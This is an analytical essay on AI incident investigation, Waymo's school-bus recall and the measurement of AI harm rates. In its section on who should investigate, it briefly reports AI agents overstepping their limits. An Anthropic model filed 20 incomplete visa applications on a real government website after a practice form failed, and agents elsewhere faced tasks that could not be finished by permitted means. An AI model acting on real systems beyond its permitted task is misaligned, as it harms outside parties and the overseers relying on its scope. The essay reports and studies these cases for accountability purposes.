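An agent's log may contain a patient's whole referral letter. Deleting logs early protects patients from a leak, but an investigator may need those logs months later. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after a violation of its usage rules. Some approved customers could arrange for providers to keep nothing.

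A 30-day limit on keeping logs is too short for failures like the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days. A hospital that discovered an error that late would no longer have the log.

Ezell and colleagues recommend storing data for a default period, which the organisation extends when it suspects an incident, and for longer where harm is more likely or more severe. Incident reports would contain redacted extracts, and investigators could request the rest. Replacing names with codes gives limited protection because, as Sidhu and colleagues warn, people can sometimes work out whose data it is. A hospital could keep the list of actions, versions and permissions for two years, since it contains little about patients' health, and store the full text for six months under stricter access controls. After six months, it would lose some evidence about the agent's reasoning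 but could still establish what the agent did and was permitted to do.

When several agents work together, even complete logs may not be enough to establish the cause of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues note that the agents' memory systems may not let an investigator trace which agent passed on which information.

### Who should investigate

A company knows its own system best and can start investigating the same day. OpenAI's report also includes facts that embarrass the company, such as the advice not to stop the test. But the company chooses which questions to ask and has good reason to prefer causes it has already fixed. According to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*, critics argue that this conflict of interest gives AI companies too much control over investigations.

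Outside investigators who work by agreement with the company are more independent than its own staff, and they can be blunt. The law firm that Cruise hired, for example, was blunt about what Cruise's staff had known. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI beyond free use of its models. When they reported gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied about four times as many transcripts.

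Wijk and colleagues still depended on OpenAI's consent. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB. METR had proposed a much broader inquiry, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That inquiry, which could take weeks or months, would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the planned repairs address the cause.

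A statutory body doesn't need the company's consent to investigate. The NTSB can demand evidence and publish what it finds, but it can't fine anyone, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. It can also criticise a regulator, as it did Arizona's. Independent investigations take time, and the Tempe report appeared 20 months after the crash. An AI developer might retire a model well before then, so the body would need the power to order the developer to preserve it on the first day.

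Such a body could also compare cases across companies. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real US government website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to complete a practice form, but the form failed to load. OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks, and some of AISI's agents had faulty instructions that made their tasks look impossible. All three organisations may have had the same problem, an agent that couldn't finish its task by permitted means, but each investigated it separately.

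The US has tried something similar for cyberattacks. Its Cyber Safety Review Board, which had no power to compel evidence, blamed a 2023 theft of officials' emails on Microsoft's inadequate security culture. Microsoft corrected a public statement about the cause after repeated questions from the board. The government dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating another attack.

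Two bills in Congress would create a more permanent board:

| | Senator Markey's bill | The ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Independent, with five members whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms | Inside CISA |
| Powers | Can compel evidence, must publish its findings | Can examine major incidents after a majority vote, cannot enforce rules or assign liability |
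| Near misses | Examines them and runs a voluntary, anonymised reporting system | No reporting system among its main provisions |

The details come from ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* and Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. Markey's version looks stronger because a board inside CISA would find it awkward to conclude that the agency's published advice on AI agents and critical infrastructure had contributed to an incident. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s to avoid the same conflict of interest.

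Both bills concern cyber incidents, so neither board would be likely to examine a death from a stroke that the triage tool missed. The hospital and the supplier would usually have to investigate the death themselves, and each would have a reason to blame the other. They could agree in their contract on an outside investigator for serious cases, which logs each side must keep, and how long the supplier must store the software version that was running at the time of an incident.

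## Correcting the fault and checking that the correction works

Even when an investigation finds a real cause, the repair that follows can leave much of the danger in place. The best publicly documented example is Waymo's driverless taxis, which kept passing stopped school buses after the company updated their software to prevent it. US drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be about to cross the road.

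### From the first event to the recall

In mid-September 2025, Waymo installed a new software release on most of its fleet. On 22 September, one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), identifies this as the first known event of its kind. On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus and then drove around it, close to children getting off. This may be the same event.

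NHTSA learned of the Atlanta event from a media report and opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on 17 October. Although the agency had only that one report, it reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that earlier incidents were very likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

Waymo's engineers had also noticed that the cars were passing buses more often. They traced this to a feature that keeps the cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. The new release had changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, so it could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and drive the car on to clear the road. On 30 October, a company committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

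In a letter on 5 November, Waymo also assured the school district in Austin, Texas, that it had made updates to resolve the problem. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). They counted 19 illegal passes of school buses since the school year began, about 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo's letter. In one, a student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.

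Some of the five passes may have involved cars that had not yet received the correction. Waymo had updated every car by 1 December, so a missing update can't explain another pass on that date, which CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* reports. Waymo nevertheless refused to suspend service and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

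NHTSA had asked Waymo on 24 November whether it planned to file a recall. Waymo filed one on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, and reported 12 citations and no collisions. Nobody had to bring in a car, because Waymo owned them all and had finished installing the remedy, a software update, 23 days before filing. The filing was still useful because it put the supposed cause, the remedy and its completion date on public record, and NHTSA could compare later incidents with that date.

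### What happened after the recall

On the morning of 12 January 2026, another Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026).

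The November correction was meant to keep a car waiting for a bus, but it could not help when a person told the car there was no reason to wait. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, although the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran the story under the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The NTSB's inquiry, HWY26FH007, also covers the other Austin passes.

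Waymo's explanation may have been too narrow from the start. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, objects that it doesn't match the videos. In many of them the car does not visibly slow down, he writes, so it can hardly have been waiting for the bus before driving on. *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded six passes since May. Any pass before mid-September would need a different cause, since the faulty release had not yet reached most of the fleet.

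On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later school bus passes. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and replaces the earlier evaluation. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the correction. The query was still open later in November 2026. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

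NHTSA's finding that most of the incidents it counted came after the correction may be less serious than it sounds, because the period after the correction was much longer than the one before. Suppose the cars passed 20 buses in the nine weeks before the correction and 30 in the 36 school weeks after it. Then 60% of the passes would have come after the correction, even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than 60%. As Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out, the published filing hides the total, so outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures.

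Waymo's point about citations is partly convincing. Schools were open for roughly 20 weeks between the end of March and early November, so a continuing problem should have produced citations if Austin's cameras and police were working as before. But this is evidence about whatever Waymo changed in 2026, not about the correction it declared complete in November 2025. Some events also don't result in citations, including the first one Waymo knew of.

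### Reproducing the fault and choosing a repair

The first step in a repair is to reproduce the fault. Engineers can run the old software on recordings of each event until it makes the same mistake, then run the corrected software on the same recordings. If the supposed cause does not reproduce an event, that event probably has another cause. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asks Waymo for much of what an outsider would need to check this work, including the software version in each incident, the video, the role of remote staff and the results of every test.

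Engineers then have several ways to correct the behaviour:

| Correction | What it could mean for school buses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the model | Train it on more examples of flashing lights and stop arms | May change other behaviour in ways that are hard to predict |
| Add a rule | Never move while a stop arm is out | Fails if the software doesn't recognise the bus |
| Narrow the operating limits | Avoid scheduled bus stops at pick-up times | Needs reliable timetables, and some journeys take longer |
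| Suspend use | No driverless service during school-run hours | Passengers may travel with human drivers, who also pass buses |

Waymo's correction was closest to a rule, because it stopped the software from prioritizing a clear road over waiting for the bus. Koopman argues that the company should have put stopped school buses outside its operating limits until it could handle them. He notes that school districts publish their bus stops and times, and that Austin has had a bus-tracking app since 2016.

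Waymo has narrowed its cars' operating limits in response to other faults. After it emerged that the cars could drive into floodwater, Waymo tightened their weather limits by 20 April 2026 while it was still working on the software, according to NHTSA. It also restricted freeway driving that April, after six events in which cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) shows that the timing of lifting such a restriction matters. Waymo lifted the freeway restriction after some operational changes, and on 18 May seven cars drove into closed lanes around San Francisco Bay. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and lifted the restriction on 25 June.

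Even that repair seems to have been incomplete. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after more trouble in construction zones, and the company stopped freeway driving across the US. It then filed another recall over closed lanes but had not finished a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

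The best argument for continuing to operate in Austin was that human drivers also illegally pass school buses. The school district had issued more than 7,000 violations for this, and Waymo's safety chief claimed in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) that the November updates had made the cars better than people at stopping for school buses. Waymo's recall filing mentions a comparison with human drivers but gives no figures.

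Koopman calculates the opposite, that Waymo's cars do worse than human drivers. He divides 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars in Austin to get 12%, and puts the figure for human drivers at roughly 1%. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, because its cars average about 1,000 miles a week, perhaps four or five times as many as a typical private car. Adjusting for distance reduces the gap from twelvefold to between two and three times. Neither side has published the number of passes per stopped bus encountered, which would settle the matter.

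Without that number, Waymo had little basis for rejecting even a partial restriction. Passing one more stopped school bus could have killed a child, while avoiding known bus stops for a few weeks would have required some detours.

### New faults and staged release

A correction can also introduce a new fault. The school bus problem came from a change to how the software predicted other road users. A rule against moving could leave a car waiting indefinitely behind a parked bus with a jammed stop arm, where it might block an ambulance. Before each release, engineers should retest the software on every past failure and on situations in which the new behaviour would be wrong.

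Staged tests cover only the conditions their designers thought to include. The Austin district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test in a car park, but recorded two or three more violations afterwards.

Releasing the correction to a few cars first limits the harm if it is faulty, but leaves the old fault in the other cars until they are updated. Waymo's roll-out took 12 days. A staged release also allows a fair comparison, because for a short time cars with and without the correction meet the same buses on the same streets. To make this comparison, the company must record the software version with every event. The results are easier to interpret if the update changes only one thing, but Waymo's update included other improvements to behaviour around school buses.

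### How many recurrences show that a repair has failed

Before releasing a correction, the provider should write down how many recurrences, over how much use, would show that the correction had failed. Otherwise the provider can describe almost any later figure as progress. Waymo's recall filing does not give such a threshold.

Austin's counts allow a rough check of the correction. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had recorded 19 passes by 20 November and 23 by 23 January, when the NTSB opened its inquiry. Schools were open for perhaps six or seven of the nine weeks in between. At the earlier rate of 1.5 passes a week, the district would have recorded about 10 more in that time, but it recorded four.

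If passes happen independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly *k* events is:

e^(−λ) × λ^*k* ÷ *k*!

With λ = 10, the probability of four or fewer is the sum of the terms for zero, one, two, three and four events:

e⁻¹⁰ × (1 + 10 + 50 + 166.7 + 416.7) ≈ 0.029

If the correction had done nothing, the chance of the district seeing so few passes would have been only about 3%, so the correction probably helped. But the evidence is weaker than that figure implies. Koopman quotes an assistant police chief who put the total at 24, which could mean a fifth pass after November. That would raise the probability to about 7%. The earlier rate of 1.5 a week is also uncertain, because it is based on only 19 events.

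The fault may remain even if the rate falls. Suppose Waymo had aimed to cut passes by 90%, from an expected 10 to one, and had agreed in advance to treat four or more as a failure. A useless correction would have about a 1% chance of being accepted, and one that met the target would have about a 2% chance of being rejected. Austin's four passes would have counted as a failure in January, more than nine months before NHTSA opened its query.

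Weeks are a poor measure of use because a fleet that doubles meets about twice as many buses, so NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo says its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the US. If 3,000 of these each week involved stopped buses, ten weeks without a car passing one would be enough, by the rule of three, to show a rate below 1 in 10,000.

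The provider should also count every recurrence of the dangerous behaviour, whatever caused it. Under a rule that excluded human error, Waymo could have left out the January incident, in which a car passed a bus while children were boarding, because a remote assistant had made the mistake. The children were in no less danger than if the software had made it.

### Updates that the regulator approves in advance

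NHTSA does not approve vehicle technology before it goes on the road, so Waymo could install its correction without prior approval. By contrast, a manufacturer generally needs the FDA's agreement before it sells an AI medical device in the US, and again before it makes a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve some of these changes in advance. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can release any update that follows the plan without a new application. The plan for the stroke triage tool might allow retraining on scans from new scanner models if the tool still finds at least 90% of blocked arteries on a fixed set of test scans. Extending the tool to detect bleeding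 in the brain would still need a new review.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received software-version updates, so many hospitals may be using a version other than the one the FDA first reviewed. The figure doesn't show how many of the updates changed the AI itself, or whether they made it safer. Sebin and Karaman Sebin add that records only incompletely link software versions with later adverse events, so the effect on safety is hard to determine.

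The school bus case supports both fast updates and fresh review. Waymo took 18 days from deciding on a correction to finish installing it. If a regulator had first reviewed the correction for 90 days, Austin could have expected about 19 more passes at the earlier rate, unless the cars had stayed off the road. But the release that caused the problem was also an update that needed no outside approval. A reviewer might not have thought of school buses either, but could have asked whether the cars still stopped for everything they had stopped for before.

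A sensible compromise would let a provider release a correction at once if it makes the system more cautious. The provider would keep the operating limits narrow in the meantime and submit its evidence within a fixed period. A change that lets the system do more, or alters how it interprets its surroundings in general, could wait for review. It will sometimes be hard to tell which kind of change an update is. Change control plans have a similar weakness, since a manufacturer can only write tests for problems it foresees.

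EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* reports that Waymo favours further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time. A company that updates its cars every few weeks has reason to want a lighter procedure. Any new procedure should still require the company to publish the date by which it considers the fault corrected, because NHTSA's query depends on that date. NHTSA also uses such queries for ordinary software, and in October 2026 it opened one into Ford's Maverick pickup after drivers reported that the rear-view camera still froze following a recall update.

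### Passing the correction on to others

Other companies may have the same weakness. If they bought the same part, recalls can get the fault corrected in their products too, though sometimes slowly. In February 2025, Volvo Trucks recalled 13 vehicles over loose hardware in their battery packs. Four other manufacturers then filed recalls, and several of the five had to expand theirs repeatedly. The supplier, BorgWarner, did not file a recall for the packs themselves until the end of May, and that recall eventually covered 543 packs. NHTSA is now examining how the companies decided which vehicles to include and whether the repairs worked.

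AI products that share a component could follow the same pattern. If forty hospitals use a language model on its provider's servers, the provider can correct a fault for all of them at once. A hospital that downloaded its own copy keeps the fault until someone there installs a corrected version, and the provider may not know that the copy exists.

Correcting a fault across companies is harder when they share a mistake but no component. Waymo's recall form has a space for other manufacturers that bought the defective product, but it is empty because Waymo built the software for its own cars. Another developer may also have designed its cars to get out of a bus's way. Its engineers can read the recall report, but nothing in the recall process appears to make them check their own software for the fault. Similarly, a second supplier could build a sepsis model that relies on doctors' antibiotic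 orders, as Epic's first version did, and would learn of the problem only from the published research. The CVE catalogue would not list either fault because it covers only security flaws.

A regulator could send a description of each confirmed fault to every company with a similar system and ask for test results within a month. Companies would have less reason to resist if they shared test cases instead of code. For example, Waymo could describe each failed encounter in enough detail for a competitor to rebuild it in simulation, including the position of the bus, the state of its lights and the movements of the other cars.

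## Estimating how often AI causes harm

Shared test cases may keep one company from repeating another's mistake. They can't show whether AI systems hurt people more often than last year, or more often than people doing the same work without AI. For that, someone needs a rate, which is the number of harmful events divided by the amount of use. Public databases mostly supply a count, and a count depends on three things:

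recorded incidents = amount of use × harmful events per use × share of events recorded

Only the middle term measures how dangerous the systems are. The count can rise while that term falls.

### What the incident databases collect

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. An editor approves it and decides by hand whether it describes a new incident or one already on file. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,805 reports that editors had linked to 815 incidents. In one of these incidents, a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent. According to the database's summary, 24 workers went to hospital, while according to one of the linked reports, 54 needed treatment. The database counts this as one incident, the same as a single false sentence in one patient's record.

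Most reports come from the press, so the database over-represents newsworthy events. In September 2026, its front page showed five recent additions. Two were about police officers who had used licence-plate readers to follow partners or rivals. One was about a man accused of making fake sexual images, and another about a knife attacker who had reportedly planned his crime with ChatGPT. In the fifth, note-taking software had reportedly added illegal drug use to an Australian patient's record. Only the fifth involved software going wrong in a high-risk setting. One of the police cases had been in the news in 2022, and late additions like this keep raising the totals for past years.

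A newspaper is unlikely to hear of a patient whose treatment came late because the stroke triage tool missed a blocked artery.

The OECD's monitor relies mostly on software that searches the news. According to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, the monitor added about 330 reports a month in 2025, when the AI Incident Database held 1,140 incidents in total. Automation makes the monitor quicker and broader. However, the software may count one event twice when two newspapers describe it differently, and it can't find events that no newspaper covered.

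The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tracker takes its cases from the AI Incident Database. A language model sorts them by cause, such as whether the harm was intentional, and by type of risk, such as privacy or misinformation. This makes categories easier to compare, but any incident missing from the database is also missing from the tracker. A category may be large only because journalists often write about it.

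California requires companies that test driverless cars to report every collision. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the driverless-car incidents in an AI incident database from January 2019 to February 2025, to test how well the database tracks events on the road. The database had at most four incidents a month, while California received up to 22 reports. The correlation between the two was 0.12, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together and 0 that they were unrelated. Allowing for late press coverage raised it only to 0.20.

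Some of the mismatch may have arisen because the database included Teslas with a human supervisor and a few incidents outside California. Even so, the database would have been little better than chance at showing whether a month was good or bad for driverless cars in California.

### What the AI Index counts could mean

Stanford University's annual AI Index takes its widely quoted incident totals from the AI Incident Database. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) gives these totals as 149 in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of about 55% a year.

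If incidents double while use triples, the rate falls by a third. If use and danger stay the same but press attention doubles the share of events that reach the database, the count also doubles. Nobody knows how much either changed between 2023 and 2025, so the same totals fit very different histories:

| Change in use | Change in share recorded | What happened to harm per use |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Rose to 2.4 times its earlier level |
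| Tripled | None | Fell by 19% |
| None | Doubled | Rose by 21% |
| Tripled | Doubled | Fell by 60% |
| Doubled | Halved | Rose to 2.4 times its earlier level |

The last row could apply if journalists had grown bored with AI failures and covered only the worst.

Williams and Scurrell call the totals severe underestimates, and they are very likely right. They also read the increase as a sign that deployment is growing faster than safety work, but the totals can't show that without a measure of how much AI is used. The undercount wouldn't affect the trend if it stayed the same from year to year, but nobody has shown that it did.

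Abraham and colleagues could measure how much driverless cars were used, because California also collects data on the miles they drive. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database hardly changed, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. They attribute the incidents to growing use rather than growing danger. But a fall of that size could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.27), so the data are also compatible with no improvement.

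### What companies tell investors

If companies described AI failures in their official filings, researchers could use those to fill gaps in the press record. To check whether companies do this, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, took 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database and matched 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the US. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and special reports for the 12 months after each incident.

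Only seven of the 307 incidents (2.3%, 95% interval 0.9% to 4.6%) could be identified in the filings, three of them only through a lawsuit or other legal consequence. For another 278, the filings contained only general language about the same kind of technology or harm, such as a warning that automated driving carries risks. Two of the 42 incidents rated severe could be identified in the filings.

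The disclosed cases mostly involved large sums or legal proceedings. Zillow reported a loss of about $304 million from closing a business that used an algorithm to guide its house purchases. General Motors reported $478 million in restructuring costs at Cruise after the San Francisco crash.

This is weak evidence of concealment, because US law requires companies to tell investors only what is financially important, and most of these incidents probably weren't. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307, and few individual failures would affect the financial results of companies that large.

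The search may also have missed some disclosures. Chincholikar and Chawla read the complete filings for 40 incidents that they had classed as undisclosed and found no missed disclosures. But they drew 20 of these from the 22 incidents with no related language, and only 20 from the other 278. The result is therefore compatible with a miss rate of up to 14% among those 278. Even at that rate, companies would have disclosed fewer than one incident in six.

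The study's main limitation for estimating rates is that it starts from incidents the press found. It can show that filings leave out some of these incidents, but not how many incidents are missing from both sources. It also doesn't cover private companies, which were responsible for 243 of the excluded incidents.

### What the FDA's database leaves out

Medical device manufacturers are legally required to report problems to the FDA, so its database should depend less on news coverage. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies bacteria and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of them. The database doesn't record how many people use a device, so the reports can't be converted into a rate per user. The glucose monitor's 275 reports would be alarming if it had 1,000 users,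 but not if it had a million.

A low number of reports can also be misleading. One remote heart monitoring platform had only two, but in both, an emergency alert had failed to reach the intended staff.

None of the reports includes the location of the event, and 32% have no date, compared with 22% of reports for medical devices in general. The two reports filed as deaths both concern glucose monitor users, and neither contains any reason to blame the device. A count based on report category alone would therefore include two deaths, although the devices may have caused neither.

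Better forms would fix some of this, but reports of single incidents can't capture errors that only show up across many patients. Suppose a device estimates that each of 100 patients has an 80% chance of having a disease, and 30 turn out to have it. The device greatly overestimates the risk, but no individual result looks like a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease could still be healthy. Doctors who find a tool useless may also stop using it without filing a report.

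### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driverless cars are the one high-risk use of AI with a good public measure of exposure, and only because Waymo publishes its mileage. NHTSA does not require operators to report their fleet size or mileage, so it does not adjust its crash counts for either. Waymo reported 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025 and 200 million by February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

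The most recent peer-reviewed comparison appears to be Waymo's own. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), company researchers led by Kristofer Kusano compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with human rates calculated from police reports and state mileage figures. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) gives the main result as 79% fewer crashes with injuries.

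The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US car insurers fund, has since done its own analysis. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough to count, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 900,509 in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. If crashes follow a Poisson distribution, these counts give a rough 95% interval of 60% to 76% fewer crashes.

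Earlier comparisons point the same way:

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Human benchmark | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2024 | 7.1 million | Crash rates adjusted for underreporting | 55% fewer police-reported crashes, 80% fewer with injuries |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Claims against drivers in general | 88% fewer claims for property damage, 92% fewer for injury |
| Waymo, 2025 | 56.7 million | Police reports and state mileage | 79% fewer crashes with injuries |
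| IIHS | About 50 million | Police reports, without freeways | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer with injuries |

The insurance figures are useful because a claim doesn't depend on whether anyone called the police. They also address the objection that Waymo's cars are newer than average, since the reductions were still 86% and 90% in a comparison with recent cars with driver assistance.

These four tests cover overlapping miles, so they are not independent. They also measure only crashes and claims. When Waymo filed its recall over illegal passes of school buses, it knew of no collisions they had caused, so that fault would not have changed the crash rate.

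#### Which crashes to count

Operators of driverless cars have had to report scrapes that a human driver would never report to the police. Counting them all would bias a comparison with human drivers against Waymo, so the insurers' researchers read each description and judged whether a "reasonable person" would have called the police. They judged that this was true of only 22% of 736 crashes, which included other companies' crashes and crashes with a supervising driver (Carrier Management, 2026).

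The result depends heavily on this filter. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 455 reports of driverless Waymo crashes from 2021 to 2024. Divided by 50 million miles, that is about nine per million miles, more than twice the human rate. The two datasets don't match exactly, but a critic and a supporter could use much the same crashes to reach opposite conclusions.

However, a moderately different filter would change the result little. Jang had a language model apply written rules to the same kind of reports, and it classified 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable. If Waymo's count rose in proportion, from 64 to about 79, its rate would still be 61% below the human rate. Errors in the benchmark probably make Waymo compare less favorably with human drivers, because more than half of human crashes go unreported (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

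#### Matching the roads

Collision Repair Mag explains that the insurers' comparison left out freeways because Waymo was not operating on them during the study. Freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would have made the human drivers look safer. The result also doesn't cover Waymo's later freeway driving.

Two fleets on the same type of road can still drive on different streets, at different hours and in different weather. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles but only 35% lower in San Francisco, so an overall figure depends partly on where the cars drove most. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher, but that figure means very little because at the average human rate the 555,000 miles it drove there would produce about two crashes. Human ride-hailing drivers in the same city would be a closer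 match than drivers in general, and Chen and Shladover used such a benchmark for San Francisco in 2024.

#### Empty cars and crashes without mileage

Crashes involving driverless cars are less likely to cause an injury partly because the cars are often empty. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody in it. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those with a driverless car caused an injury, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. For driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Having no driver to injure is a real benefit, but the figure for occupied cars is more relevant to a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a taxi.

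Towing is also a poor guide to a crash's severity, because operators tow automated cars that can't restart their own software, even if the cars are undamaged. In 791 crashes only the automated car needed a tow, while the other party needed one in 159.

Other operators publish too little mileage data to calculate a crash rate, but some comparisons don't need mileage. Every rear-end crash between two cars has one that hits and one that is hit, so human drivers as a group hit and are hit equally often. For every 100 serious rear-end crashes in which an automated car was hit from behind, Jang found about 12 in which it hit the car ahead (95% interval 5 to 23). This ratio would make automated cars look safer than they are if they provoked crashes by braking abruptly, but Jang found no sign of that in how the cars were moving at impact. The ratio can't show whether automated cars crash more often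 overall than human drivers.

### Why the mileage is too small for deaths

Deaths are much rarer than crashes. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US death rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At that rate, between two and three deaths would be expected if humans had driven Waymo's first 200 million miles.

Even if Waymo's cars had covered that distance without a death, by the rule of three their true death rate could still be as high as 1.5 per 100 million miles, slightly worse than the human average. Showing that they were no worse than human drivers would take about 210 to 270 million miles without a death. Showing a rate 80% lower, in line with the reduction in injury crashes, would take roughly 1.2 billion. More miles would be needed if any death occurred, or if there were doubts about whether results from older software still apply.

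The national rate is also the wrong benchmark because it includes country roads and freeways, where speeds are higher, while most of Waymo's driving has been on city streets. A fair comparison would use the death rate on similar streets, including deaths of pedestrians and people in other cars.

Fewer injury crashes make fewer deaths likely but not certain. A system could prevent hundreds of minor collisions and still have a rare but deadly fault, such as failing to recognise a person lying in the road. That fault would barely show in the crash figures until somebody died.

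### What a usable rate needs in medicine and infrastructure

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) recommends fixing the system, the outcome, the denominator and the period before anyone starts counting. For the stroke triage tool, a hospital group might ask: among adults with suspected stroke, how many patients with a blocked artery waited more than 30 extra minutes for treatment, per 10,000 scans that version 2.3 analysed in 2027? To answer this, and to judge whether the answer is good, it needs four kinds of record:

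| Record | Stroke triage tool | Software that balances a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Scans analysed, and how many showed a blocked artery | Hours in control, with demand and weather |
| Version | Software version and settings for each scan | Software version and settings for each hour |
| Severity | Minutes of delay, disability and deaths | Homes without power, for how long, and injuries |
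| Comparison | Delays in similar patients without the tool | Outages under conventional control in similar conditions |

Exposure should be the easiest of the four to estimate, since many providers already count uses for billing. Yet even for driverless cars, the framework's figure for total US mileage had to be estimated from Waymo's market share. Its two sources put that share at 49% and 68%, which imply totals of about 350 and 250 million miles. For the same number of crashes, the lower total gives a crash rate almost 40% higher.

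Regulators could ask for the number of uses along with the incident reports. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* proposes that manufacturers tell the FDA every quarter about significant changes to the training data and the conditions of use, and manufacturers could report the number of patients on the same form. Many companies would first have to start monitoring their tools. Williams and Scurrell cite an analysis in which only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch.

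The hardest part of estimating how often AI causes harm is comparing outcomes with and without it, and incident databases don't include that comparison. In MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening, there were roughly 82 interval cancers in the group screened with AI support and about 93 in the group screened without it. An incident database could list every interval cancer in the AI group as one that AI-supported screening had missed, but it would list none from the other group because no AI had read those mammograms.

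Without random assignment, a comparison can be badly misleading. If grid operators switch to manual control whenever a storm approaches, the software will have the better record because it runs in good weather. The operators could instead keep manual control for storms and choose at random which ordinary days the software runs, but the result would apply only to ordinary days.

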